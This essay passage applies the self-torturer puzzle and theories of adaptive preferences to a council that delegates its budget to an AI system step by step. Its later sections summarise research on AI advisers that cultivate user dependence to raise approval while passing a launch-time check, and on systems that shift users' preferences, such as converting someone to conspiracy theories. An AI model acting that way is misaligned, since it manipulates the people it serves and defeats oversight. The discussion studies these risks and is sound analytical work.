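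The self-torturer's mistake depends on what he knows about the series. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac version of him who forgets the earlier settings, blames his pain on an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time, and each choice seems rational, even though he ends up in agony. A councillor who wins a seat after step 5 and hears only the case for step 6 is in much the same position. Elections could therefore produce a chain in which no individual vote deserves criticism, but the council as a whole does because it has the minutes of all ten votes.

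### What a way back would add

The self-torturer's dial only turns one way, and Tenenbaum and Raffman keep that rule in their own version of the puzzle. Because reversibility is one of the three conditions of the small-steps proposal, we should also consider the puzzle without that rule.

If he could turn the dial back by one setting, he never would, because he prefers every setting to the one just below it. Now suppose that he can go back to 0 if he repays everything he has earned and adds $50,000 from his savings. At setting 1,000 he gladly accepts. But he still prefers 1 to 0, so the next week he starts again. Each cycle takes a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, and leaves him $50,000 poorer. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it hard to deny that someone prepared to do this is irrational, even if cyclic preferences are sometimes acceptable. Decision theorists call a person who can be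 exploited in this way a money pump, and Portmore reports that many of them condemn cyclic preferences for this reason.

A council that may undo its latest step within the year has the first kind of way back. If each review finds that the latest step was an improvement, the council will never use this power. A power to cancel the whole arrangement is more useful, because by step 10 the council may well want to use it. But if cancelling only returns the council to the start with the same preferences, step 1 will look as attractive as it did before. What the council learned the first time round may not prevent this. The self-torturer knew all the relevant facts from the beginning, so he needs something other than more information.

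### Costs too small to feel

The most direct reply is that the steps only seem harmless. *Self torture and group beneficence* (Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, 1997) defends standard theories of rationality and argues that Quinn's case does not show they need revising.

Tenenbaum and Raffman explain how the reply works. During a trial period, the self-torturer experiences the settings in different orders and describes each as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then receives a report of how often he used each description. Since he can easily tell the first setting from the last, the frequencies must differ between some neighbouring settings. In their illustration, he calls one setting "slightly painful" in 96.3% of trials and the next in 96%, and calls them "moderately painful" in the rest. He can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but he would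 be unreasonable to ignore the record. He should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and stop when avoiding the extra pain is worth more to him than another payment.

A short proof by Tenenbaum and Raffman supports part of this. Quinn wanted a version of his case in which nobody could tell neighbouring settings apart, even by comparing both with a third setting. The proof shows that this is impossible. If any setting that matches one of two neighbours also matches the other, then setting 3, which matches setting 2, must also match setting 1. Setting 4 must then match setting 1 too, and so on until every setting matches every other. This contradicts the assumption that the last setting hurts and the first doesn't. So some neighbouring settings that seem the same when compared directly can be told apart by comparing both with a third.

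Distant comparisons also need far less evidence. To detect a difference between two frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, one needs roughly this many descriptions of each setting:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 3.7% and 4%, that comes to about 64,000. If the frequency kept rising by 0.3 percentage points per setting, it would reach 33.7% after a hundred settings, and a few dozen descriptions of each would be enough to distinguish 33.7% from 3.7%. A council produces one budget a year, so it is unlikely to be able to measure the loss from a very small step by comparing this year with last year. But it may detect the total loss by comparing this year with the year before step 1.

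Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, in which case a record of how he described other moments is irrelevant to him. They add that the puzzle survives even if each step hurts noticeably but only slightly, since most people would accept a slight pain for a large sum. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that extra money matters less the more someone has, so he will eventually refuse. But he may already be worse off than at the start by then, and larger payments could delay his refusal further.

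Their last objection concerns Barry, a man with the same preferences as the self-torturer, whose chronic back pain matches the pain at some high setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't detect. It seems clear that he may accept. If the undetectable extra pain at that setting outweighed the money, he would have to refuse, even though nobody will make him a second offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good solution must permit a person to take the money in a one-off choice but not to keep taking it at every setting of the dial. They call this requirement non-segmentation. It rests on a strong intuition, but a defender of the standard theory can answer that we should distrust intuitions about harms too small to feel.

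The idea of hidden losses fits the council better than the self-torturer. Pain matters because of how it feels, so an increase that nobody feels may not be bad at all. Control over a budget is a matter of what the council can do and what happens when it objects, so the council can lose control without feeling anything. Most of the losses that councillors would overlook are therefore unmeasured rather than imperceptible.

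| What the council may lose | Would a councillor notice from one year to the next? | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that a majority must say yes (step 7) | Yes | The written rules |
| Amendments that change the draft | Probably not, if they fall from 40 to 39 | A count that goes back to step 4 |
| Complaints that reach a councillor | Probably not | A log that begins before step 1 |
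| The ability to write a budget unaided | No, while nobody tries | A practice budget written without the system |
| Its standing as the real author of the budget | Perhaps not | Measurement would help but would not fix a boundary |

The last row is vague in the same way that "heap" is. A council could count every amendment and complaint and still not know in which year the budget stopped being its own work. The councillors' feeling that the budget is theirs comes closest to being lost imperceptibly, because a feeling can fade as gradually as the current rises.

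### Risks that add up

Some chains do no gradual damage. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe two ways smoking might cause cancer, without claiming that either is medically accurate. On one hypothesis, each cigarette damages the lungs a little and the damage accumulates. On the other, each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a fatal mutation and otherwise leaves the smoker as healthy as before. Hidden harms that grow with each cigarette might explain when to stop in the first case, but not in the second, because every cigarette carries the same risk.

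If each step has a probability $p$ of causing the disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step carries a 2% risk of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total risk is about 18% after 10 steps and 64% after 50, though no step is riskier than the first. Suppose each step brings a benefit worth 3 and the disaster would be a loss of 100. The expected loss from a step is 2, so the step is worth taking. The calculation is the same at step 50 as at step 1, so a person who reasons this way takes either every step or none.

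Tenenbaum and Raffman find this result hard to believe. It seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit before the danger gets too great. Similarly, a parent might skip the child's car seat on one short trip but be unwilling to skip it on every one. The result depends on their assumptions that each cigarette is as enjoyable as the last and that the smoker's preferences are stable, but the tension remains for anyone who would accept a 2% risk each time and never accept a 64% risk in total.

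Some of the council's risks may have this form. Once the system can move money without a vote, each year might bring a small chance that it cuts a service the town is legally required to provide and that nobody notices in time. Stopping the chain at step 8 would not end this risk, because each further year of using the system at that step would add another small chance of the same failure.

Checking the latest step and checking the whole chain are both poor ways to find such a risk. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, about 82 out of 100 councils will get through ten years without one, and both checks will show success for all of them. Their clean record is weak evidence of safety, since they had an 82% chance of it even with this risk. They need an estimate of the risk itself, perhaps from near misses or from many towns that use the same system, and it must cover every year they intend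 to run it. If the failures share a cause, a formula that assumes they are independent will usually overstate the chance of at least one, but several towns may then fail together.

### Planning where to stop

Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Ranking a thousand settings one by one would be hopeless, so he can consider a coarser series, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. White sets out a rule that the philosopher Erik Carlson developed for this. The self-torturer may find that he prefers 300 to every lower setting on the list, while 350 is clearly worse than at least one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300. If a finer list would still give him clear answers, he should use that instead.

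When he arrives at 300, though, he will prefer 301. Quinn answers that a reasonable plan remains binding if it was based on correct expectations about everything that has happened since, including this preference. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different reason for keeping to the plan, which Tenenbaum and Raffman examine. If the self-torturer abandons his plan now, he can expect to abandon any later plan too and end up at 1,000, so he should expect to regret abandoning this one.

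Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a rational person should expect to slide. Suppose he plans to stop at 25, goes on to 26, and stops there for good. He has more money, feels no more pain as far as he can tell, and finds the result acceptable. It is hard to say what he did wrong. White agrees that the example needs an answer but does not think it refutes the case for plans.

White's own objection concerns a person who never makes a plan and wrongly assumes that he will stop before the pain gets too bad. He makes a serious mistake, but it can't be breaking a plan, since he had none. Failing to plan can't be his main mistake either, because another man with no plan might stop in time and so avoid that mistake. White accepts that making a plan is useful practical advice, and denies only that plans explain why going to the end is irrational.

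Portmore adds a duty to make the plan. In his view, the self-torturer must choose a reasonable stopping point and resolve to stop there, at the latest by the time that going on without a resolution would risk taking him past every reasonable point. After that, he should advance only if he can do so without reconsidering where to stop. If he resolved to stop at 50, the resolution was meant to withstand the predictable temptation to go on to 51, so treating that temptation as a reason to reconsider would be a poor response to his reasons. This duty explains what the man who never planned did wrong, though White would still ask what was wrong with the unplanned man who stopped in time.

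White proposes judging each step by the plans a person could reasonably have made, whether or not he made one. The self-torturer may move to the next setting only if that move could have been part of a plan that was rational to adopt at the outset. On this view, he is responsible for going from 0 to 400, not just from 399 to 400. White credits the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou with the related suggestion that we can resolve some of these paradoxes by paying attention to the different levels at which an action can be described. A vote for step 8 is also a vote to continue handing over the town's budget, and a councillor should be able to defend it under both descriptions.

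This gives weight to options no longer available, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy. White answers with an example. Someone promises to buy milk on the way home, stays at a pub until the nearby shop has closed, and would now have to walk a long way to another one. The extra distance would excuse him if the shop had closed early by chance, but he caused the inconvenience himself, so he has to justify the evening as a whole.

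The rule is harder to apply to the council, because White limits it to periods for which the person knew enough to make a plan, and in which nothing relevant has changed in a way he couldn't have foreseen. Before step 1, the council doesn't know what AI systems will be able to do in eight years. It may be able to plan the rest of the chain by step 4 or 5, once it has seen a full draft and perhaps visited a town that has gone further. From then on the rule applies, and the council can't defend step 8 merely by saying it improves on step 7.

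Paul's problem returns here in a different form. The self-torturer can tell which plans were reasonable because he could sample every setting, but a chooser who can't value the later states can't rank the plans that lead to them. This may be manageable for a council, which can learn a good deal from other towns, but the problem may be as serious as Paul thinks for a person considering whether to let a system run most of her life.

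### Projects with no decisive step

Tenenbaum and Raffman do not think the self-torturer needs a plan. They start from projects such as writing a book. An author has to spend many hours at her desk, but no particular hour is necessary. On many afternoons she would rather read another newspaper article, and reading it wouldn't stop her from finishing. But if she gives in every time, she won't finish the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman call such a project vague, because what counts as completing it has no sharp boundary and no single act determines whether she completes it.

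Over the whole period, the author must do enough work to finish. At any given moment, she also has permission to write even when reading would be better considering that moment alone. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality. The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. He may stop at any setting that achieves both, and he is irrational if he never stops. Barry's injection is a one-off and not part of a series that threatens his pain-free life, so he has no permission to refuse it and should take the money.

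A council that described governing its own finances as a vague project could refuse step 8 without having to show that the step would do any harm. That is an advantage when supporters can always point to the hours the next step will save and opponents can't point to any damage it would cause.

But the permission doesn't specify when to use it. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that people regularly manage to stop in time. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web usually stops with enough time left, without having chosen the minute beforehand, presumably because some psychological mechanism makes her stop. A council has no comparable mechanism, so somebody has to put the question of stopping on the agenda and win a majority. This is a good reason for an institution to have a plan, even if individuals can do without one.

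White worries more generally that permission to work on a vague project can't apply in every situation. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, and a philosopher wants to stay in her office and work on an article about rationality. Working on it would serve a vague project of hers, but she could finish the article just as well at home, and staying would probably shorten her life considerably. She plainly ought to leave. The natural explanation is that one shouldn't pass up a substantial gain for an act that makes no appreciable difference to any project. But by that principle, the self-torturer should also take the $10,000 every time. White finds that the account has no way to separate the two cases.

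Elson argues that no new theory is needed, because vague projects only produce more instances of the sorites paradox. His example is a shepherd, first described by Richard Tuck, who wants to build a cairn before dark. No single stone turns a pile into a cairn, so the shepherd may as well put off fetching the next one, and by that reasoning he never starts.

Elson then makes the case precise. A cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight. The cairn is worth 200 units to the shepherd, and each stone costs him 4 because he misses a television programme. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until nightfall, for a net gain of 140. Waiting another half hour is better until the two and a half hours are up, and then it is worse. When nobody has fixed how many stones make a cairn, waiting still becomes worse at some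 point, but that point is unknown or indeterminate. So the claim that waiting is always better is false, and ordinary decision theory never recommended waiting all day.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated something like this. In a note, they say that the self-torturer isn't just looking for the point where bearable pain ends, because at every setting he is also asking whether a little more pain is worth the money. Elson answers that this comparison can produce a sorites too. He gives the self-torturer invented utilities, in which money is worth 5 units per setting and pain grows by about a third each time:

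$$U(k) = 5k - 1.333^k$$

The total peaks at about 32, at setting 10. Setting 11 is slightly worse, and by setting 16 the total has fallen to about −19. Real preferences are less exact, so the peak is a zone in which no setting is clearly best. Elson thinks the self-torturer should pick any setting in that zone. At any setting outside it, the self-torturer would know he could have done better.

The same numbers show a weakness in whole-chain evaluation. At setting 14 the total is about 14, well above the start but less than half of what he had at setting 10. Someone who compared only the present with the beginning would approve of setting 14 and might approve of continuing. Carlson's rule avoids this by comparing each candidate with all the earlier settings on the list. A council that has reached step 7 should therefore compare its position with step 4 as well as with the time before step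 1. The best arrangement may have been the one in which the system drafted the whole budget and the council still argued over every line.

Elson does not claim to have solved the whole puzzle. If an increase in current truly makes no difference to how the self-torturer feels, it is hard to see how he could be right to refuse $10,000 for it, and Elson says that this troubles every view, including his own. The council can largely set that difficulty aside, because its losses can matter without being felt. But the self-torturer can look back from setting 16 and see that he has gone too far, because he still values pain and money as he did at setting 0. The council is in a worse position, because it can rely on the same comparison only if its priorities have not changed.

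## When each step changes the standards used to judge the next

Even if its preferences are not circular like the self-torturer's, a council can reach a result it would have voted against at the start. This can happen if, after each step, the council cares a little less about what that step took away.

### The same ten steps under two sets of standards

Suppose the town cares about service quality, such as how soon potholes get filled, and self-government, meaning how far residents and their councillors decide what the town spends. Each of the ten steps adds 1 unit of service quality, and step $k$ removes $0.2k$ units of self-government. At the start the council gives both a weight of 1. The last three columns of the table show what happens if the weight on self-government then falls by 0.1 after every step. All the figures are invented.

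| Step | Self-government lost | Net gain at the starting standards | Weight on self-government at the vote | Weighted loss | Net gain as the council judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | +0.52 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.56 | +0.44 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
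| 7 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | +0.44 |
| 8 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | +0.52 |
| 9 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.64 |
| 10 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| Total | 11.0 | −1.0 | | 4.40 | +5.60 |

If the weight stays at 1 and the council can see the loss from each step, small steps work as their advocates hope. Steps 1 to 4 are gains, step 5 is a tie, and the council refuses step 6. It finishes 2 units ahead, the best result available, without having to foresee anything about step 10. The whole chain would have scored 10 − 11 = −1.

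If the weight falls, the council sees a loss at step $k$ of

$$0.2k\,(1.1 - 0.1k)$$

This never exceeds about 0.6, while the gain in service quality is always 1, so every step passes. Step 10 takes away ten times as much self-government as step 1 but looks exactly as attractive. By then the council gives self-government no weight, so it scores the whole chain at +10. Nobody deceived the councillors, and they made no arithmetic errors. Mistakes made in small steps get corrected when the standards are fixed and the losses are visible, but they may not be when the standards change.

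The result depends on how fast the weight falls. If it fell by only 0.05 after each step, the council would refuse step 8, but at 0.06 it would approve all ten. Even that refusal may not last. The weight at that vote is 0.65 and the step becomes acceptable at 0.625, so one more year of getting used to the system could be enough. Smaller steps would not help either if the weight depends on how much the council has handed over rather than on how many votes it has held.

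None of this shows that real councils change in this way, which is a matter for experiments on value change.

### A theory on which approving every step is enough

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker thinks step-by-step approval can be a sound measure of progress even when preferences change. Economists usually judge an economic system by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which becomes awkward if the system also shapes those preferences. They would then be using what *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system".

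His answer is a form of step-by-step evaluation. A moment counts as an improvement if things are at least as good as they were just before, judged by the preferences the person holds at that moment. An improvement path consists of such moments and ends with a definite gain.

For this to mean progress, an improvement path must never lead back to where it began. Von Weizsäcker argues that it won't if preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value the life they have more highly than they would if they were living another one. Someone with the opposite tendency, who always longs for what she lacks, could go round in a circle and feel better all the way. For adaptive preferences he proves, under some further conditions, that there is a function $V$ such that

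$$V(x_1) > V(x_0) \iff \text{an improvement path leads from } x_0 \text{ to } x_1$$

So $V$ can rank ways of living much as a utility function does for someone whose preferences never change. Von Weizsäcker's later paper, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), makes the stronger claim that economists can judge welfare under changing preferences if and only if those preferences are adaptive.

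The council in the table fits this theory well. The longer it uses the system, the more it favours it, and each step is an improvement by the standards the council holds at the time. On this theory, the end of the chain therefore ranks above the beginning, although the council at the start ranks them the other way round. Unlike the self-torturer, this council will never want to go back to the start, but it can still end up with an arrangement it would originally have refused.

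Christoph Vanberg, another economist, presses this point in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. He considers a person who prefers $x$ to $z$ but would happily move from $x$ to $y$ and then from $y$ to $z$. Von Weizsäcker says $z$ may then be considered better than $x$. Vanberg replies that this mixes two points of view. The person judges that moving directly from $x$ to $z$ is no improvement, while somebody else, presumably the economist, judges that $z$ is better.

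Von Weizsäcker supports his ranking with the axiom that someone offered a choice between staying put and following an improvement path would choose the path. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less plausible for acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco.

Judged by the council's starting standards, whether the path is worth taking depends on how far ahead the council plans. Suppose it takes one step a year. The town is then better off than at the outset for eight years, level in the ninth and 1 unit worse off in the tenth, for a net gain of 11 units over the ten years. If the town stays at step 10, it loses 1 unit of that gain each year, so nothing is left after twenty-one years. A starting council that planned for ten years could knowingly accept the whole path, but one that planned for thirty should refuse it.

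Vanberg also sees a danger of coercion. If $z$ is better, a person who declines to jump there must be mistaken about her own interests, and a policy maker could claim to help by forcing her. Similarly, a national government that knew how much councils come to like step 10 might propose skipping the votes. Vanberg would instead respect what people choose without ranking the outcomes. That protects each of the ten votes, but it gives the town no way to judge whether the chain went well.

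### An adviser whose influence grows with use

In the table, the weight falls without anyone pushing it down, but an AI system might have a reason to push. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), Oberman models an adviser that can only talk. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle, and some have thought it safe because a person can always ignore what it tells her. Oberman accepts this for a single exchange and asks what happens over a long relationship. His everyday example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

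In the model, $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. With that probability she does what the adviser's message directs, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

$\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message $m_t$ increases it. Flattering messages and ones that encourage dependence have a high $\eta$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ slows the growth as reliance approaches its maximum.

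The adviser's reward is the person's approval. In each round it can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or it can cultivate reliance with a slightly less useful message that costs it $c$ in approval. Cultivating can pay off later because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher. This adds $\alpha\varepsilon_t$ to their approval in every round. Starting from no reliance, a cultivating message is worth sending if

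$$\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} > c$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ measures how much the next round counts compared with this one, so the left side adds up all the extra approval still to come. An adviser optimised for short relationships should simply answer, but one whose $\gamma$ is above the threshold $\gamma^* = c/(\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta))$ does better to cultivate.

Oberman works through a case with $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and no fading. If a memory wipe ends each session after 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round gains about 0.097 in later approval, less than the 0.1 it gives up, so the best-scoring adviser never cultivates. With 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, so the adviser does cultivate. Without memory wipes, it would cultivate for 64 rounds and then stop, with the person following its advice about 47% of the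 time. The three cases have the same reward for approval and differ only in how long the relationship lasts.

This is why a check at launch gives little protection. Suppose a safety team confirms on the first day that the person mostly ignores the adviser, and that no single message can move her behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every later message will pass the same test, because the limit rises with her reliance. Oberman proves that the level of reliance the team certified puts no limit on the eventual loss, short of losing everything. For any smaller loss, a sufficiently patient adviser can pass the check and later cause a greater one.

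A critic could say that Oberman chose a test that was bound to fail, because its limit moves with the thing it is supposed to limit. A fixed cap on reliance does work better in the model. It limits how far the person can fall below what she could secure by her own choices, but someone has to enforce it throughout the relationship, and the conversation must not be able to loosen it. With a discount factor of 0.95, Oberman's general bound is informative only if the cap is below 5%. Wiping the memory at short enough intervals removes the incentive to cultivate. Neither measure reverses what the adviser has already done in the world.

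An inspector who looks only at how much each message changes a person's behaviour will also miss messages that recommend exactly what she was going to do but still make her more dependent. Oberman also considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what she would have chosen herself. She loses nothing in practice, but she could not resist the adviser if it stopped being benevolent.

These results describe a simplified person, and Oberman offers no measurements of real people. He treats reliance as a single number and assumes that she never uses the advice to form her own plan, as a driver might if she inferred from a strange detour that there was traffic ahead. He also holds her skills constant, although he thinks they would really decline with disuse. The incentive to cultivate depends entirely on the assumption that approval rises with reliance.

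Oberman also leaves changes in what the person wants to future work, so the connection with the council's falling weight is an inference from the link between reliance and approval. Up to step 6, the budget system is an adviser because the council can still reject its drafts. If councillors who rely on the drafts also rate them more highly, a yearly review of their satisfaction partly measures how much they have come to rely on the drafts.

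### Whose verdict counts

The table gives three total scores for the same ten steps. The starting council scores them at −1, and the final council scores them at +10. Scoring each step by the standard the council held when it voted on that step gives +5.6. A council that puts weight $w$ on self-government scores the whole chain at $10 - 11w$, which is positive for any weight below about 0.91. The council would therefore reject the full chain before step 1 but narrowly approve it after step 1, when the weight has fallen to 0.9. Even then, it would rather stop at step 5.

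*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this disagreement for AI systems that act on people's behalf. It gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind she might be in, and the AI system's actions can move her from one state of mind to another. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have. The council's situation is ambiguous in this sense because a weight of 1 favours stopping at step 4 or 5 and a weight of 0 favours taking every step.

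One of their examples is Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it showed him some anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Suppose the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, much as the council does. It loses 100 points once for converting him and gains 100 points in each later round, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two rounds.

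Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but only because he happened to start with sensible ones. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have kept him one. Carroll and colleagues add the case of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept following those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

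They compare eight ways of settling whose preferences count and find faults in all of them. Some reward the system for influence that people would not want. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is the best policy in many settings. A cautious rule would restrict the council less. Steps 1 to 4 are gains at every weight between 0 and 1, so a council that took only the steps that all its possible successors would approve could still take those four. But that depends on the disagreement being very simple, since it concerns only one weight and the costs are known.

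Carroll and colleagues also point out that retelling an example, without changing its mathematics, can make the same influence look welcome. The same ten rows of the table could describe two different towns. In one, councillors came to see that their line-by-line debates had mostly protected a few members' favourite projects, and they rightly cared less about keeping the debates. In the other, councillors merely got out of the habit of governing.

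Loyalty to the starting standards also has a cost that grows with time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what the assistants have learned. In each period a person's values $V$ move towards her assistant's record of them, $M$, with strength $\alpha$, and towards the values that suit current circumstances, $E$, with strength $w$. The record catches up with her at rate $\lambda$. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out random variation and the influence of neighbours, these rules imply that her values trail behind by

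$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

If an assistant pulls on her values four times as strongly as it learns them, her lag is five times what it would be without one. She may not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when its record of their values matches the values they hold, even if both suit the world badly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They cite Paul to support letting values change, since anchoring people to their present values could deprive them of transformative experiences.

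Their argument against freezing old standards is sound within limits. But they build the right answer into the model as $E$, so they can always tell adaptation from decay. If a council's weight on self-government falls from 1 to 0, the council has no such answer to check whether circumstances called for the change.

### Later approval as evidence

The final council's opinion deserves some respect because it has lived with both arrangements, while the starting council had lived with only one. The −1 in the table is based on the assumption that the starting council knew what it would lose with each step, but real councillors would have had to guess. Von Weizsäcker suggests that people may resist change partly because they know their present situation and not the alternatives. A council that had gradually come to a better view of public finance, as Callard's aspirants gradually acquire their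 values, would also look back with approval.

But the council might approve no matter what had happened. If it gives no weight to self-government, it will score the chain at +10 whether the town lost 11 units of self-government or 110. Approval is evidence that the chain went well only to the extent that approval would have been less likely after a bad chain. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of councils approve after a good chain and 60% after a bad one, a council's approval raises the chance that its chain was good from 50% to 60%. If councils always approve, whether the chain was good or bad, the chance stays at 50%.

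The council may have changed its mind because it corrected a factual mistake. If it discovers that each step reduced self-government by only half as much as it had feared, the chain scores 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 even at the starting weight, and the starting council would have approved the chain had it known. A later council can repeat the old calculation with the new facts and the old weights to see how much of its approval remains. This check is useful but strict, because it can exclude real learning about what matters. Someone who has learned to appreciate music may have discovered no new facts about it, only that it matters more than she thought, and the calculation would treat that as a mere change of weight.

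Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a way to judge such changes without first deciding which weights are correct. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. On her provisional account, legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz, and spends weeks listening until he loves it, has changed legitimately. A woman who comes to love jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her has not, although she ends up with the same taste.

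She also describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system kept showing them videos about it, and she finds this case ambiguous. The council is most like this person. Nobody coerced it, and it could have voted no at any step. But since step 1 it had learned from the system's own summaries what residents wanted, and no councillor set out to care less about self-government.

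Under Ammann's criterion, a designer can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones, so a system that held the council to its starting standards for ever would also fail. She accepts that her approach means forgoing some changes that many people would welcome, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a magic button without consulting them.

A harder problem arises if the council has to apply the criterion to itself. Directing one's own changes is close to self-government, which the final council no longer values. So the council might agree that it had not directed the process but fail to see why that matters. Outsiders can at least find out who proposed each step, which alternatives the members saw, and what happened when somebody objected.

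Researchers who look for changed values in real conversations with AI face a related limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a change as distortion only if the user later expresses regret or discomfort and connects it with the AI's influence. This reasonably guards against false alarms, but it can't detect a change so complete that the person has no regrets. Oberman notes that in the social theorist Steven Lukes's account of power over what people want, those affected likewise report no grievance. A complaint from the final council would therefore be much stronger evidence than its approval, because the councillors would be objecting despite ten years of growing used to the system.

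## How reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change

Suppose that the final council does complain. Ten years after step 1, a new majority decides that the town should write its own budget again. Before each step, the council checked that it could undo that step within the year, so the new members may assume that they can go back now. But nobody ever checked whether the council could undo all ten steps together.

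In mathematics, that would not matter. If two operations $f$ and $g$ each have an exact inverse, then so does the series that applies $f$ and then $g$:

$$(g \circ f)^{-1} = f^{-1} \circ g^{-1}$$

If every step can be fully undone, the whole sequence can be reversed by undoing the last step first. The small-steps proposal requires only that the council can undo each step at an acceptable cost. Those costs can add up to more than the council can accept, and undoing a step may leave some of its effects in place.

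### The cost of going all the way back

For illustration, suppose that undoing the latest step always costs 1 unit, and that each later step adds 0.5 to the cost of undoing an earlier one. After $k$ steps, step $j$ has $k-j$ later steps on top of it, so a full return costs

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[1+0.5(k-j)\right] = k + 0.25k(k-1)$$

The council has 20 units to spend.

| Steps taken | Cost of undoing the latest step | Cost of undoing them all | Can the council afford a full return? |
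|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 13.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 17.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 22 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 32.5 | No |

After step 8, the council correctly finds that it could undo that step for 1 unit, just as it found for each earlier step. But step 8 also raised the cost of a full return by 4.5 units, so the council can no longer make one. A council that checks only the latest step would miss this, because undoing the latest step costs 1 unit at all ten steps.

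The extra 0.5 represents the difficulty that remains after the council has undone the later steps. If undoing each step also removed every difficulty that step had caused, the council could work backwards at 1 unit a step, and a full return after ten steps would take only 10 units, which it could easily manage.

The 20 units may also shrink, because the council needs people and money to carry out a return. If each step reduced the total by 1 unit, the council would have 14 units after step 6, just enough for a full return. After step 7, it would have 13 units but would need 17.5.

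### Why earlier steps become harder to undo

One cause is that people lose skill at work they no longer do, and researchers have begun to measure this among people who rely on AI. If the council cancels step 8, it regains its say over emergency transfers at once, but its members have not argued over a budget line by line since step 5.

Staff also leave. Once the system drafts the whole budget, the town has little reason to keep three budget officers. The town can advertise the posts again later, but the new officers won't know what the old ones knew, such as why the swimming pool's heating bill doubles every few winters.

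Meanwhile, other people come to rely on the delegation. Departments write their requests in the format the system reads, the payroll software takes figures from it every night, and contractors sign agreements on the assumption that the town can move money in any month. The council never voted on these arrangements, but it would have to replace them to return to step 3.

How hard it is to go back also depends on whether rivals do the same. If neighbouring towns approve contracts in a day, a town that returns to a three-month budget round may lose bidders. When the council took step 1, working slowly was no disadvantage, because every other town was slow too. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues similarly that companies that insist on strict human oversight may become unable to compete with those that don't.

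Kulveit and colleagues also describe anticipatory disinvestment, which can begin before anyone delegates anything. When people expect AI to take over a type of work, employers stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it as a career. So a council that pauses at step 3 for five years may find it harder to go back after the pause than before it, even though it took no further step.

### The travellers and the train

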